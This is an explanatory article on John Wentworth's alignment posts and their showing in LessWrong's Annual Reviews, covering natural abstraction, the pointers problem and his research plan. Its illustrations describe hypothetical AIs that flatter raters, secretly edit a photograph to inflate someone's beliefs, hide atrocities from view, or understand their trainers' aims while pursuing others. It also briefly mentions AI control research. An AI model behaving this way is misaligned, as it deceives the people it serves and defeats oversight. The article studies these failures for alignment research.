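# John Wentworth's alignment posts in the LessWrong Annual Reviews

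## How the LessWrong Annual Review works and which of Wentworth's posts it chose

John Wentworth is an independent researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want them to. He publishes mostly on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the risks of advanced AI, as johnswentworth, and often works with David Lorell. His research is mostly theory, while much other alignment research consists of experiments on existing AI models. He wants to know what an agent, a goal or a concept is in mathematical terms, because he thinks nobody can reliably give an AI a goal without knowing what form goals take inside it. Researchers call this kind of work agent foundations.

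The idea common to his posts is natural abstraction, a summary of part of the world that keeps the information relevant far away and that many different minds would learn to use. A tree, for example, has thousands of leaves and vastly more molecules, but almost none of that detail affects anything a hundred metres away. The relevant information at that distance is where the tree stands, how tall it is, its rough shape and whether it is in leaf. A hiker looking for shade and a drone avoiding obstacles would both benefit from tracking much the same facts and ignoring the rest.

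According to Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, the world can generally be summarized as trees can, with a few numbers in place of astronomically many. Most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and a wide range of minds converge on them. For alignment, the convergence matters most. If it holds, an AI that learned about the world in its own way would still form something close to the human concept of a tree, and perhaps of subtler things too. This is easy to believe for trees but much less obvious for honesty or wellbeing.

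### From nomination to final vote

In the Annual Review, LessWrong's members revisit posts that are one to two years old and vote on which have held up, whereas votes on a new post mostly reflect first impressions. LessWrong likens the process to peer review. Each Review is named for the year its posts were published, not the year of the vote, so the 2020 Review opened in December 2021 and produced its results in February 2022.

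Raymond Arnold, a LessWrong team member who has announced most of the Reviews, described the current procedure in *The 2023 LessWrong Review* (2024). For two weeks members nominate posts by casting preliminary votes, and a post needs two positive votes to advance. Four weeks of discussion follow, in which anyone can write a review, which is a comment assessing what the post added and whether its claims have held up. The site also prompts authors to review their own posts. A post needs at least one written review to reach the final vote, which lasts two weeks. Only members whose accounts predate the year under review can vote.

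Few posts meet these requirements. In the 2022 Review, members nominated 579 of the year's 5,330 posts, according to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* (2024). Of those, 363 had the two positive votes and 168 went on to get a review. Even the post ranked last in the final vote had therefore got further than about 97% of the year's posts. Critical reviews count too, so a critic can help a post reach the final vote by reviewing it. A commenter under *Are we full of bullshit?* (2025), the announcement of the 2024 Review, pointed out that this gives critics a reason not to review a post that nobody else has reviewed, and proposed that critical reviews should not count towards the threshold.

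In both rounds, voters rate a post by strength, where 1 means good, 4 means quite important, and 9 means a crucial piece of intellectual progress. They can also give negative votes. A vote of strength *n* uses *n*(*n* + 1)/2 points, so these three ratings use 1, 10 and 45 points. Each voter has 500 points, enough for eleven 9s or fifty 4s, and the software scales down all the votes of anyone who exceeds that limit. Because stronger votes use disproportionately more points, the system discourages voters from concentrating their points on a few favourites. It also favours people who read a lot, as another commenter on the 2024 announcement complained, since a casual reader will not know enough posts to use all 500 points.

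### Whose votes count most

LessWrong gives extra weight to members with high karma, the total of other users' votes on a member's posts and comments. The first Review covered posts from 2018, and only members with at least 1,000 karma could vote. Later Reviews let others vote too but still distinguished between the two groups. Arnold's *Voting Results for the 2020 Review* (2022) ranks posts by the votes of the 1,000+ group and lists everybody's votes in a separate spreadsheet. When the LessWrong team awarded that year's prizes, it also looked at a combined ranking in which a vote from the 1,000+ group counted three times.

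First place depended on whose votes were counted. Voters as a whole put microCOVID.org, a calculator of COVID risk, first by a wide margin. The 1,000+ group and users of the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for alignment research, preferred a long technical report forecasting when transformative AI would arrive. Arnold found little difference in which other posts made the top ten.

Starting with the 2023 Review, the team dropped the cut-off at 1,000 karma. According to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* (2025), the software instead multiplies each vote by the member's "Strong Vote power". This number grows with karma, but each step up takes roughly twice as much karma as the one before. Most long-standing members have a multiplier of about eight or nine, and a few reach 14. The 2024 Review used the same system.

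The ranks mainly reflect the judgement of LessWrong's established members, who cast most of the votes even without any weighting. In the 2022 Review, 121 of the 333 voters had 1,000 karma or more, and they cast 2,801 of the 5,007 votes. Many established members have read Wentworth for years and share much of his outlook on AI risk, so they are informed judges of his work but much less independent than anonymous referees from another field would be.

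One commenter on the 2024 announcement argued that the Review is bad at finding popular nonsense, because it looks for posts that people still like and doesn't try to falsify them. The commenter wanted an "anti-review" for posts that had seemed brilliant and turned out to be wrong. Someone else replied that people can already find these by checking which of the highest-karma posts do badly in the Review. The results of the *2019 Review* (2021) offer some support for this reply. In them, Oliver Habryka, who leads LessWrong, reported little correlation between a post's original karma and its place in the vote, in that year or the year before. Evidently members change their minds, or at least different members vote. But the Review is still a vote by the same community, so a high rank for a theorem doesn't show that its proof is correct.

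The Review is small but has grown. The first had 59 voters. The 2020 Review had 211 voters and 400 nominated posts, of which 121 received a review. *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* (2023) reports 238 voters and 452 nominated posts, of which 149 were reviewed. Turnout peaked at 408 voters in the 2023 Review. For the latest Review with results, *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* (2026) reports 363 voters and 671 nominated posts, of which 196 had a review and a positive vote total.

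### Prizes, books and the Best of LessWrong

Authors and reviewers have both received money. For the 2020 Review, the team provided $10,000 for posts, and readers' donations, which the team matched, added $3,540. One donor gave Wentworth an undisclosed sum for "Alignment By Default" and twice as much for "When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth", an essay unrelated to alignment. Reviewers shared another $3,600. In the 2022 Review, the team awarded prizes of $200, $100 or $50 to 31 of the 227 reviews.

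The more lasting reward is a place in the "Best of LessWrong". For the first three Reviews, this meant a set of printed books, the last of which, *The Carving of Reality*, came out in August 2023 with posts from 2020. According to Arnold, the team filled the books by going down the ranking until it ran out of pages, skipping posts that did not suit print. Later Reviews have had no book. In February 2024 the team moved to an online collection with artwork for each post, covering the top 50 of every Review up to then, and it has announced 50 places for each later year. Since the 2023 Review, the site has also displayed reviews with 10 or more karma beside the winning posts, so later readers can see criticism of them.

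### Wentworth's results

Nine of Wentworth's alignment posts have won a place in the collection. Six appear in *reviewWinnerCategories.ts* (2024), a file in the site's public code that sorts winners by subject without ranking them. The other three are "Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails", "Natural Latents: The Math" and the 2024 postmortem on the alignment field. The published lists number posts from zero, so the ranks given here are one higher.

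| Review | Post | Rank | Best of LessWrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Alignment By Default | top 50 | Yes |
| 2020 | The Pointers Problem | top 50 | Yes |
| 2021 | The Plan | 22nd | Yes |
| 2021 | Selection Theorems | 25th | Yes |
| 2021 | Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Project Intro | 90th | No |
| 2021 | How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency | 91st | No |
| 2021 | The Telephone Theorem | 105th | No |
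| 2021 | Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem | 106th | No |
| 2021 | Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Project Update | 120th | No |
| 2022 | Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails | 26th | Yes |
| 2022 | Just Retarget The Search | 40th | Yes |
| 2022 | Why Agent Foundations? | 42nd | Yes |
| 2022 | Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets | 57th | No |
| 2022 | Look For Principles Which Will Carry Over To The Next Paradigm | 70th | No |
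| 2022 | Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc | 75th | No |
| 2022 | The Plan – 2022 Update | 83rd | No |
| 2022 | We Choose To Align AI | 92nd | No |
| 2022 | Call For Distillers | 110th | No |
| 2023 | Natural Latents: The Math | 17th | Yes |
| 2023 | The Plan – 2023 Version | 61st | No |
| 2023 | Why Not Subagents? | 79th | No |
| 2023 | Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI? | 88th | No |
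| 2023 | Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets | 96th | No |
| 2023 | Symbol/Referent Confusions in Language Model Alignment Experiments | 140th | No |
| 2024 | The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem, and What To Do About It | top 50 | Yes |

Most of the winners are prose arguments about what alignment requires. The 2021 posts that report the mathematics of natural abstraction finished between 90th and 120th out of 149. A technical post can finish low even when hardly anyone votes against it, because rank depends on the sum of a post's votes and readers who cannot follow a derivation will probably not vote on it. "Natural Latents: The Math" still ranked 17th, the best exact rank of any post in the table. "Natural Abstractions: Key claims, Theorems, and Critiques", a long examination of Wentworth's programme by other researchers, ranked three places higher in *Voting Results for the 2023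 Review*, so voters evidently valued the programme and the criticism of it about equally. Comparisons between years are rougher because turnout and weighting changed.

The 2024 postmortem is the only post by Wentworth recognisable from the summaries on LessWrong's page of that year's winners. In it, he accuses the field of working on easy problems instead of important ones.

The collection also has at least a dozen of his posts on other subjects, including "Being the (Pareto) Best in the World", which came fifth in the 2019 Review, and "Making Vaccine".

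Wentworth has been nearly as prominent for his reviews as for his posts. Arnold praised him after the 2019 Review for assessing many posts and showing how they fitted together. In the 2020 Review he received $500 for his reviews, the second-largest reviewer's prize after one of $600. "The Case Against AI Control Research", from the 2023 Review, is probably his best-known review. It criticizes the post that finished first that year, which argues for safety measures that would work even if an AI tried to subvert them. Arnold did not fully agree with the review but wrote that no other had changed his views so directly. The site now shows it beside the winning post.

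The Review of posts from 2025 has no results yet. LessWrong has opened each recent Review in early December and published the results the following February, so these results will probably come out in February 2027. Wentworth has at least one eligible post, "The Plan – 2025 Update", which appeared on LessWrong on 31 December 2025, a few hours before the cut-off.

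## Whether an AI would learn human values: "Alignment By Default" and "The Pointers Problem"

Both of Wentworth's winning alignment posts from 2020 address the problem that an AI can know a great deal about people without anyone being able to make it act on what they value. In *Alignment By Default*, he asks whether ordinary training might solve this problem by luck, and puts the chance at about 10%. In *The Pointers Problem*, published a few months later, he explains why it is hard to say what solving it would mean.

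### From predicting people to modelling their values

"Alignment By Default" argues that any sufficiently good predictor of human affairs must contain human values somewhere, and that the hard part is finding them. Wentworth begins with an extreme case, a simulation that tracks every molecule in a group of people. It would predict everything they do, including what they do because of their values, so in one sense it contains those values. But nobody could give an AI those values as its goal, because nothing marks which patterns of molecules amount to a value. Wentworth calls this missing information the embedding, a specification of where in the model the values are.

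The same holds for trees in a molecular simulation of a forest. Yet researchers who looked inside neural networks trained on images found that "tree" often corresponded to something simple, such as a single artificial neuron or one direction in the network's internal activity. Wentworth attributes this to natural abstraction. He argues that noise swamps the molecular detail before it can affect anything far away, and a network with limited capacity couldn't represent all of it anyway, so the network keeps only the summary.

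A commenter, Donald Hobson, doubted the evidence, suggesting that the neuron the researchers had picked out might respond to green things and not to trees. Wentworth replied that the network had been trained to make pictures that a second network couldn't tell from real ones, and that the second network would have exploited such a crude concept. Hobson answered that the network as a whole might represent trees in some complicated way while that one neuron tracked greenness, and Wentworth accepted this as plausible. This concession is awkward for the argument, which needs concepts to be easy to locate as well as present.

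Wentworth treats "human" as an abstraction, like "tree", and values as a property of humans, much as a branching pattern is a property of trees. He gives a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict, including neural networks, would end up with a simple embedding of human values. His largest doubt is about how properties of natural abstractions work.

### Why the training data must be bad, but not too bad

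At this point the AI has a model of human values but does not pursue them, just as a historian can understand a tyrant's values without sharing them. Wentworth imagines training the AI further on data about what people want, to make it pursue those values. Such data are always a proxy for human values, and a capable learner will normally learn the proxy, including its flaws. He thinks noise in the data might prevent this.

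Suppose people rate an AI's advice. They usually prefer good advice, but they also reward flattery, so "what is good for this person" and "what this person will rate highly" give similar but not identical predictions. If the ratings are noisy, the AI cannot easily tell which fits better, and it may settle on what is good for the person because it already has that concept. It would then be using its model of human values as "a proxy for our proxy", as Wentworth puts it. With cleaner or more plentiful ratings, the reward for flattery becomes visible and the AI learns to predict the raters instead. With much worse ratings, the ratings don't direct the AI to human values at all. The data have to fall between these extremes, and Wentworth warns that this window "may not even exist".

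Wentworth expects most of the objectives that developers use to miss the simple embedding of human values, because they are so far from human values that even a little data is enough to tell them apart. Developers could try many objectives and keep the AIs that seem to behave well, but this selects for seeming to behave well, and nothing in the process detects deception. He therefore gives this step a 10–20% chance of success, assuming the embedding exists. Another commenter, Chris Leong, suggested a more specific reason for pessimism. A good predictor of people will also have concepts for what various groups *say* about values, and these will fit the data better than actual human values do if the data consist of what people say. Wentworth replied that this was basically where his 10–20% came from.

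Multiplying the steps gives a range of 7% (0.7 × 0.1) to 14% (0.7 × 0.2), which fits his overall figure of about 10%. This match shows only that his guesses are consistent with one another. He thinks an AI will probably have the right concept, but that training will probably fail to make it act on that concept. He roughly halves the 10% for the long term, because the AI would have to design its own successors and nobody would have a sure way to check that it was aligned.

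Evan Hubinger, a co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, pressed this point in the comments. If an AI first forms a concept of the intended goal as part of its picture of the world, it can use that concept to work out what its trainers want and do it for its own reasons. A clear natural concept of human values might even make this more likely. Wentworth mostly agreed, though he classified the problem differently. Natural abstraction alone evidently doesn't protect against an AI that understands people but doesn't share their aims.

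### Two reviews

In his review of *Alignment By Default*, Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience, accepted much of the post's background. He thought that the patterns a learner finds depend on both the world and the learner's built-in tendencies, such as expecting patterns to recur and to be localised in space. He also thought that some concepts are more natural than others. People can form the concept "head or thumb but not any other body part", but it would hardly ever occur to them. Someone who points at two power outlets one after another can expect to be understood, because "power outlet" is the concept that comes to mind.

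Byrnes had trouble with the concept of "human values", which he said could mean two things. One is the values an ideal philosopher would reach after very long reflection. Byrnes said he would not recognise this concept from ten examples, so it can hardly be a natural one. The other is whatever people mean when they use the phrase. An AI could learn that from human language even if the natural abstraction hypothesis were false, but Byrnes considered it a mess of contradictions. If an AI maximised "human values" as the average YouTube video uses the phrase, he would expect a lot of performative virtue and little improvement to the world.

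Byrnes called 10% "much too high". He also thought that if things did work out along these lines, it would be because people had used trial and error to solve the remaining problems, such as how to tell when a concept breaks down in unfamiliar situations. In that case, he wrote, people should work on those problems now. He took from the post the idea that future AIs' motivations will involve abstract concepts, and that designers should take advantage of this.

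Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, was more interested in a technique people might use deliberately than in what happens by default. Her review recasts the argument as a claim about how many labelled examples an AI needs. A learner choosing among 2^*k* possible rules needs at least *k* yes-or-no labels to be sure of identifying the right one, since each label can at best halve the number of candidates. Suppose stating the rule for human values takes a million bits in terms of raw pixels but only a thousand in terms of concepts the AI already has. The minimum number of labels then falls by a factor of a thousand. This would help a great deal, because labels are scarce and unlabelled observations of the world are plentiful. Kosoy was confident that the argument could be made rigorous, and it does not depend on the AI being a neural network.

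But an AI would still need some labels, and Kosoy's main objection concerns what it might infer from them. Some of the hypotheses that fit its data may be malign, meaning that they contain agents with their own aims. Such a hypothesis could predict accurately for a long time and then give a disastrously wrong answer. Wentworth replied that an inner agent loses influence every time it deviates from its best predictions, so it ends up with none. Kosoy answered that one irreversible catastrophe would be enough. When the AI is learning values, a malign hypothesis need not even make a wrong prediction about anything observable. For example, the hypothesis that the user is an alien pretending to be human could predict all of the user's behaviour correctly while being wrong about all of the user's values.

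Kosoy also thought Wentworth had looked harder for flaws in rival methods than in his own. Wentworth had called alignment by default a best-case scenario if it worked, because the AI would have a basically correct model of values and could pass it on to its successors. He said methods that infer a utility function from behaviour can at best approximate human values, which probably aren't a utility function. Kosoy replied that such methods could also use a better mathematical form for values, and that Wentworth's approach would need to find that form too. Wentworth agreed that his criticism applied only to versions that try to learn a utility function. Kosoy called the post "quite insightful and important, if somewhat too optimistic".

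### Did readers miss a distinction?

Wentworth told Kosoy that "approximately 100% of people" he had talked to about the post had missed the distinction between human values and their inputs. He was confident that the inputs are natural abstractions, since people care about trees, cars and other people, not quantum fields or random sets of atoms. He was much less confident about the values themselves, which vary far more between cultures than the concept of a tree does. He made the same distinction in reply to Byrnes, and said he shared Byrnes's reasons for doubt.

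The post doesn't support this account. Wentworth asks in it whether human values are a natural abstraction, and argues that they are one component of the abstraction "human". The 70% is for a simple embedding of human values, and he says nothing about their inputs. In the original discussion, he told Ben Pace, a member of the LessWrong team, that his quick test for a natural abstraction was whether people can usually grasp it from a few examples without a formal definition. He said the answer for human values seemed "an obvious 'yes'". So readers who took him to mean that values are probably a natural abstraction had read him correctly.

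Wentworth's numbers are at least consistent with the reply, since a person can be 95% sure about trees and 70% sure about values. His argument can also work with the weaker claim because, as he told Kosoy, it requires only that values add little complexity for an AI that has already learned many natural abstractions. Kosoy agreed and added a correction to the review but kept the analysis. Still, under the weaker claim the AI must learn more from the labelled data, because it has yet to learn how people weigh the things they care about. Nobody in the exchange showed that a modest amount of data would be enough, and Wentworth did not offer a new estimate.

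### The pointers problem

Even if people only care about things like trees and other people, something must still connect their concepts of these things to the AI's. In "The Pointers Problem", Wentworth studies this connection with a simplified human who has a causal model of the world, *M*, made up of variables *X*. The human chooses the action *a* that maximises

*E*<sub>*M*</sub>[*u*(*X*) | do(*a*)].

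Here *u* is a utility function, which scores how good a state of the world is. *E*<sub>*M*</sub> is the average over the possibilities in the human's model, and do(*a*) means that the human brings *a* about rather than merely observing it. A few of the variables are observations, such as light reaching the eye. The rest are latent, including almost everything people value.

The AI has a different model, *M*′, with variables *Y*. To help, it needs functions *f*(*Y*) that correspond to the human's latent variables, so that it can maximise *E*<sub>*M*′</sub>[*u*(*f*(*Y*)) | do(*a*)] using its own, better predictions. The pointers problem is to say which functions, if any, are right and what makes them right.

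For example, suppose a woman cares only whether her brother abroad is happy, and knows how he is doing only from a photograph. Before seeing it, she thinks he is equally likely to be happy or unhappy. She believes he smiles in 90% of photographs when happy and in 20% when unhappy. Seeing a smile therefore raises her estimate that he is happy to 82%, and seeing no smile lowers it to 11%. An AI could find him new friends, which would give him an 80% chance of being happy. Or it could secretly edit the photograph so that he always smiles, which would leave his chance of being happy at 50%. Finding friends would bring her estimate to 65% on average, while editing would bring it to 82%. An AI that maximises her estimate will edit the photograph, although she would much rather he had the friends.

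If a woman wants a man to be happy, having an AI maximise his actual happiness may not work, because the AI's model may describe him as billions of neurons, with no variable for happiness. One function of those neurons might track contentment and another pleasure. If the two have always risen and fallen together, past data can't show which one she means, but a drug could raise one without the other. If she also wanted her grandmother's ghost to be happy, no function could track that, because the ghost doesn't exist.

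"The Pointers Problem" opens with an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person overlooks a genocide that the pictures barely show, and the AI learns to keep mass killings out of the news. Ranking the AI's actions instead doesn't help much, because people cannot foresee all the consequences. Behaviour doesn't reveal enough either, because a person's choices contain no information about how much they value the happiness of people whom those choices never affect. An AI that adopts the human's model of the world will predict badly, but if it keeps its own model, the things the human values may not be defined in it.

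Wentworth called the pointers problem the primary conceptual barrier to alignment. He thinks it is solvable in many cases because of natural abstraction. Any good predictor would find the pattern "tree" useful, so a translation should exist for trees even if none exists for ghosts.

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, asked why an advanced AI wouldn't understand what people mean by English words. Wentworth answered that understanding isn't enough. Suppose an AI is trained to maximise how often someone presses a button, and that person promises to press it in return for a fusion generator. The AI may know exactly what the person wants and still supply a design with harmful side effects that appear only after the button is pressed. Ngo considered this a separate problem of motivation and would have reserved the name "pointers" for the problem of matching concepts. The distinction has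 become more useful since then. As a later commenter remarked about GPT-4, language models understand "pass the butter" well without a mathematical theory of reference. That is good evidence that an AI can match many human concepts, but it doesn't show how to build a training signal that rewards only what people mean.

Kosoy reviewed this post too, and found the question important but "not that novel". Wentworth had taken the name from earlier posts by the researcher Abram Demski. Kosoy also compared the problem to Peter de Blanc's "ontological crisis", in which a single agent revises its picture of the world and has to work out what its old goals mean in the new one. In Wentworth's version, the same difficulty arises between two agents.

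Kosoy thought the main thing missing was an account of the human as someone who learns. People start with many hypotheses about the world and revise their confidence in them, rather than having one fixed model. Kosoy sketched a way to define values for such a person. A loose basic model has a reward function *r*, and each detailed hypothesis *h* has a map *φ*<sub>*h*</sub> from its own states to the states of the basic model. The reward under *h* is then *r*(*φ*<sub>*h*</sub>(*s*)) for each state *s*, so the person can value unobserved things before knowing which hypothesis is true. Like Demski, Kosoy wanted the AI to start from the human's prior beliefs as well as the human's values, since the human would otherwise have no reason to trust its plans. The AI could still do better than the human by having other senses and tools, including a computer.

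In his self-review, which earned one of the $100 prizes listed in *2020 Review*, Wentworth was pleased with the mathematics and wrote that the formal version makes clear what the problem is and why it is hard. His claim is fair for the set-up but less so for the central term, because he leaves open what it means for variables in two models to correspond. The simplified human also has a utility function, though Wentworth had said in "Alignment By Default" that real human values probably are not one.

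Wentworth admitted that "The Pointers Problem" is hard to read, and wished he had first explained two of its ideas in separate posts. One is that a mind can represent a world larger than itself by working out details only when it needs them, much as a short program can define an endless list. The other is that choosing between actions requires knowing only the difference each would make, so people can care about a stranger in Mumbai without thinking about that stranger. *The Pointers Problem Distilled* later restated the argument in plainer language for a contest in explaining alignment research.

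### The disagreement with Yudkowsky

Wentworth returned to the question in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, is among the best-known pessimists about AI. Wentworth uses "delta" to mean a small difference in belief that accounts for most of the disagreement between two people. He guessed that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis and expects AIs to think in concepts alien to humans, at least where it matters.

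Wentworth wrote that a 99% chance of doom is reasonable if Yudkowsky is right about this. In that case, instructions, values and even the idea of keeping humans alive would not translate faithfully into the AI's concepts, and a powerful AI would eventually act on the differences. If natural abstraction basically works, most technical approaches to alignment become possible again. He put the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right at about 10–20%. He is therefore fairly confident in the general hypothesis, but this estimate isn't directly comparable with the 70% from 2020, which was specifically about values.

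Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he would not be surprised to find a concept of electrons in an AI. He expected AI and human concepts to differ more when they concerned action, and most when they were what he called reflective, meaning that their boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. "Easy to understand" is an example, because ease depends on how much effort a particular mind has to make. He considered both human values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) heavily reflective. This is a stronger objection than a general doubt about natural abstraction, because the hypothesis could be true of trees and still be false of the concepts that alignment needs most.

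Wentworth gave a substantive answer a year and a half later, during the 2024 Review. He wrote that an AI would of course not use "easy to understand" in its own thinking as a human does, but that the concept of what is easy *for a human* might still be a natural one for any mind that has to predict humans. He was not confident of this. Another commenter made the same case for values, arguing that people act enough like agents with goals that an efficient predictor of people would represent those goals. Neither argument implies that the AI would adopt the goals as its own. Yudkowsky had suspected that more of the disagreement was about whether machine learning can reliably give an AI any intended goal. Wentworth doubted that they disagreed on this, because he didn't expect ordinary training to do it either. He hoped that other methods would work, such as finding an AI's internal search process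 and giving it a new target.

Another commenter questioned the hypothesis itself, arguing that an AI may need concepts very different from people's to predict the world much better than they do. It could then understand human concepts perfectly well as parts of people's flawed model of the world, without using them to think about anything else. Someone else disagreed, citing work in which Anthropic and OpenAI had extracted many human-readable features from their language models. The OpenAI paper's first author replied that people heavily overrate how explainable such features are. These models also learn from human writing, so they would pick up many human concepts even if minds that learned in other ways did not.

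In the formal review of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, the reviewer said little about any of this and mainly praised "deltas" as a way to compare views. The reviewer found them less demanding than asking two people to identify the one fact that would change both their minds.

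## Wentworth's strategy: "The Plan" and the posts that support it

Wentworth doesn't expect ordinary training to give an AI the goal its developers intend. *The Plan* (2021), written as questions from an incredulous reader, sets out his alternative, which has two main steps. First, researchers clear up their confusion about agency (what agents, goals and models of the world are). Then they build an AI that learns human values correctly and acts on them, which he calls ambitious value learning. He gave this a better than even chance of working before AGI (an AI that can do most of what people can) kills everyone. His median guess was that AGI was 10–15 years away.

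### What researchers have to understand first

Wentworth uses "confusion" to mean that researchers don't know which questions matter, which approximations work, what they can safely ignore or how to divide the problem into parts. Engineers who launch satellites know all of this about their work, but nobody can say whether a bacterium such as *E. coli* has a goal, what sort of mathematical object human values are, or what makes it true that one agent is trying to help another.

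This is why he expects little from building AI systems, testing how aligned they seem and improving them. Iteration needs a good measure of success, and gradual improvement won't reach a goal that requires a different kind of design. He wants experiments mainly to test pieces of theory. In his analogy, people learned to build skyscrapers by studying metals and testing single beams under load, not by building ever taller stone towers.

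Abstraction comes first because so much else depends on it. For example, nobody can rule out a hidden agent inside a neural network without a principled way to say which parts of the network would count as an agent. Wentworth wanted a "thermometer" for abstractions, a tool that would identify the natural abstractions in a trained network or a simulated world. He hoped to have efficient algorithms to demonstrate in the first half of 2022. Engineers could then use them for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Alignment lacked agreed questions and tools, but he expected it to have both within about five years, and he said much of his optimism rested on this.

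His imaginary questioner objects that theory had moved slowly until then, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Wentworth replies that MIRI mostly asked how to design an AGI with guaranteed properties, when it should have asked how agents work in general. For example, MIRI's research on agents that copy themselves is about proof systems that prove things about their successors. Wentworth sees the same problem as a simple model of evolution, which researchers could check against real organisms. He wants one theory for cells, people, markets and AIs, and he discussed agency in both *E. coli* and financial markets on the AXRP podcast episode *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). This difference in approach is a good reason to expect faster progress than MIRI's, but it doesn't show how much faster. His five-year estimate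 came from "eyeballing the current rate of progress" and a gut feeling.

The plan does not depend much on when AGI arrives. Wentworth would change course only with 18–24 months left, because he thought he would need that long to build the best system the theory allowed at that point. He considered it a basically sound alternative to have an AI simulate people working on alignment for a very long time, but he doubted that machine learning could imitate people accurately enough in time.

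*The Plan* received one written review, and Wentworth did not review it himself. The reviewer gave it a 9, the highest rating, for setting out the open questions and leaving them with the feeling that "I could pursue that too if I wanted". The reviewer raised no objection and did not assess the odds or the five-year forecast.

### What kinds of agent does selection produce?

After abstraction, Wentworth expected to spend most of the remaining effort on what he calls selection theorems, which are results about the kinds of agent that evolution, training or economic competition tend to produce across a wide range of environments. He proposed the programme in *Selection Theorems* (2021), where he counts several older results as examples.

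One is the Kelly criterion, a rule about betting. Suppose gamblers can bet repeatedly, at even odds, on a coin that comes up heads 60% of the time. Staking everything on each bet gives the highest expected winnings, but only about 0.6% of the gamblers who do this will still have any money after ten bets. Someone who always stakes a fraction *f* of their money grows it at a long-run average rate of 0.6 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.4 ln(1 − *f*) per bet. This rate is highest, at about 2%, when *f* is 0.2. Given enough bets, people who always stake 20% will almost certainly be richer than people who stick to any other fraction. They behave as if they wanted to maximise the expected logarithm of their money, whether or not they intend to.

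Wentworth wants theorems like this to reveal what he calls an agent's type signature, meaning what the agent's parts are, what passes between them and the environment, and how they relate to the neurons or code that implement them. The best-known candidates are the coherence theorems, which show that an agent acts as if it were maximising expected utility if no other strategy would do at least as well in every situation and better in at least one. Wentworth thinks their assumptions are wrong for real agents. For example, an agent whose internal states affect its preferences can behave less like a single utility maximiser and more like a committee that accepts only changes that leave no member worse off.

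Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for his *Alignment Newsletter*, asked how such theorems would lead to a solution. Wentworth answered that anyone inferring people's values from their behaviour must assume something about what values are, and that theorems about what evolution selects for could supply a better assumption than a utility function. Researchers could also use the theorems to work out what to look for when they check whether a trained network contains an agent with its own goals. Shah found this plausible, though he was more excited about studying particular routes to AGI.

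Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked why there should be one correct type signature, since people can model humans in different ways for different purposes. Wentworth replied that a system doesn't have to fit the form a modeller would like. For example, if a quantity is almost certainly near either 0 or 100, someone who insists on a single estimate may get 50, even though the quantity is almost certainly not near 50.

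In the 2021 Review, the post got two reviews, neither by Wentworth. DragonGod called selection theorems the most promising kind of agent foundations research and compared them to results about sorting. There are *n*! ways to order a list of *n* items, and each comparison can at best halve the possibilities. Any method that sorts by comparison therefore needs at least log<sub>2</sub>(*n*!) comparisons in the worst case, whatever computer runs it. DragonGod hoped for safety guarantees that would likewise hold regardless of how an AI is built.

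DragonGod's main objection was that "agent" may be the wrong category. A language model trained only to predict text is powerful but does not much resemble the agents in the theory, so theorems about agents might not apply to the systems that matter. DragonGod wanted to study whatever optimisation produces, whether or not it is an agent. Wentworth did not reply. He had already conceded that existing theorems make bad assumptions about agents, but better assumptions about agents would not answer this objection. The objection is probably weaker now that developers train language models to pursue long tasks on their own.

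The other reviewer, Vika, called the programme one of the most useful directions in alignment theory because it applies directly to machine learning, and praised its detailed advice on how to contribute. Wentworth had promised that newcomers could make progress with little preparation. Linda Linsefors pointed to a paper she had co-written about learning algorithms in environments that respond to an agent's action probabilities as well as its actions, and Wentworth agreed that it contained a selection theorem. But during the following year's Review, Thomas Kwa commented that he had seen little research on selection theorems since the post appeared, and suggested that the problem might be too hard for the field at the time. His observation is more informative than either review because the post's main purpose was to recruit people.

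### Why an approximate goal might not be enough

In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), Wentworth argues that this theory is needed because a roughly correct goal isn't good enough. He starts with what he calls the obvious stupid idea, which is to have people label an AI's plans or actions as good or bad and train the AI to do the good ones. The labels are again only a proxy, and the AI's behaviour will look fine at first whether it learns to satisfy them or picks up a slightly different goal.

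Problems arise when the AI optimises hard. Wentworth illustrates this with a story about a Soviet nail factory. Planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it made, so it made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. They then rewarded weight instead, and it made big lumps of steel. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a proxy stops being a good one once somebody optimises for it.

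Wentworth argues that some proxies can hold up, though many people conclude that every proxy must eventually fail. His example is a device that leaks radio signals. To protect the secret signals inside, an engineer should aim for zero mutual information between them and the leak. Mutual information measures any statistical dependence, so if it is zero, the leak alone reveals nothing about the secret, however clever the eavesdropper. Zero correlation isn't enough, because correlation measures only straight-line relationships. If a secret *X* is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 and the leak is *X*<sup>2</sup>, the correlation is zero, but an eavesdropper can still tell whether *X* is 0. Wentworth calls a definition as robust as mutual information a "True Name", and he wants True Names for goals, optimisation and, if possible, human values.

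A commenter called TLW objected that nobody can confirm zero mutual information from a finite number of measurements. Wentworth replied that small errors are harmless if they are small everywhere. Suppose a proxy *v* is always within *ε* of the true utility *u*. Let *x* be the truly best option and *y* the option that the proxy ranks highest. Then

*u*(*y*) ≥ *v*(*y*) − *ε* ≥ *v*(*x*) − *ε* ≥ *u*(*x*) − 2*ε*,

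so choosing *y* costs at most 2*ε*. Goodhart's law does its damage where a proxy that works in familiar situations goes badly wrong in unfamiliar ones. TLW didn't think this answered the point, with some justice. The calculation is correct, but knowing that *v* is close to *u* in situations that nobody has tested is most of the problem.

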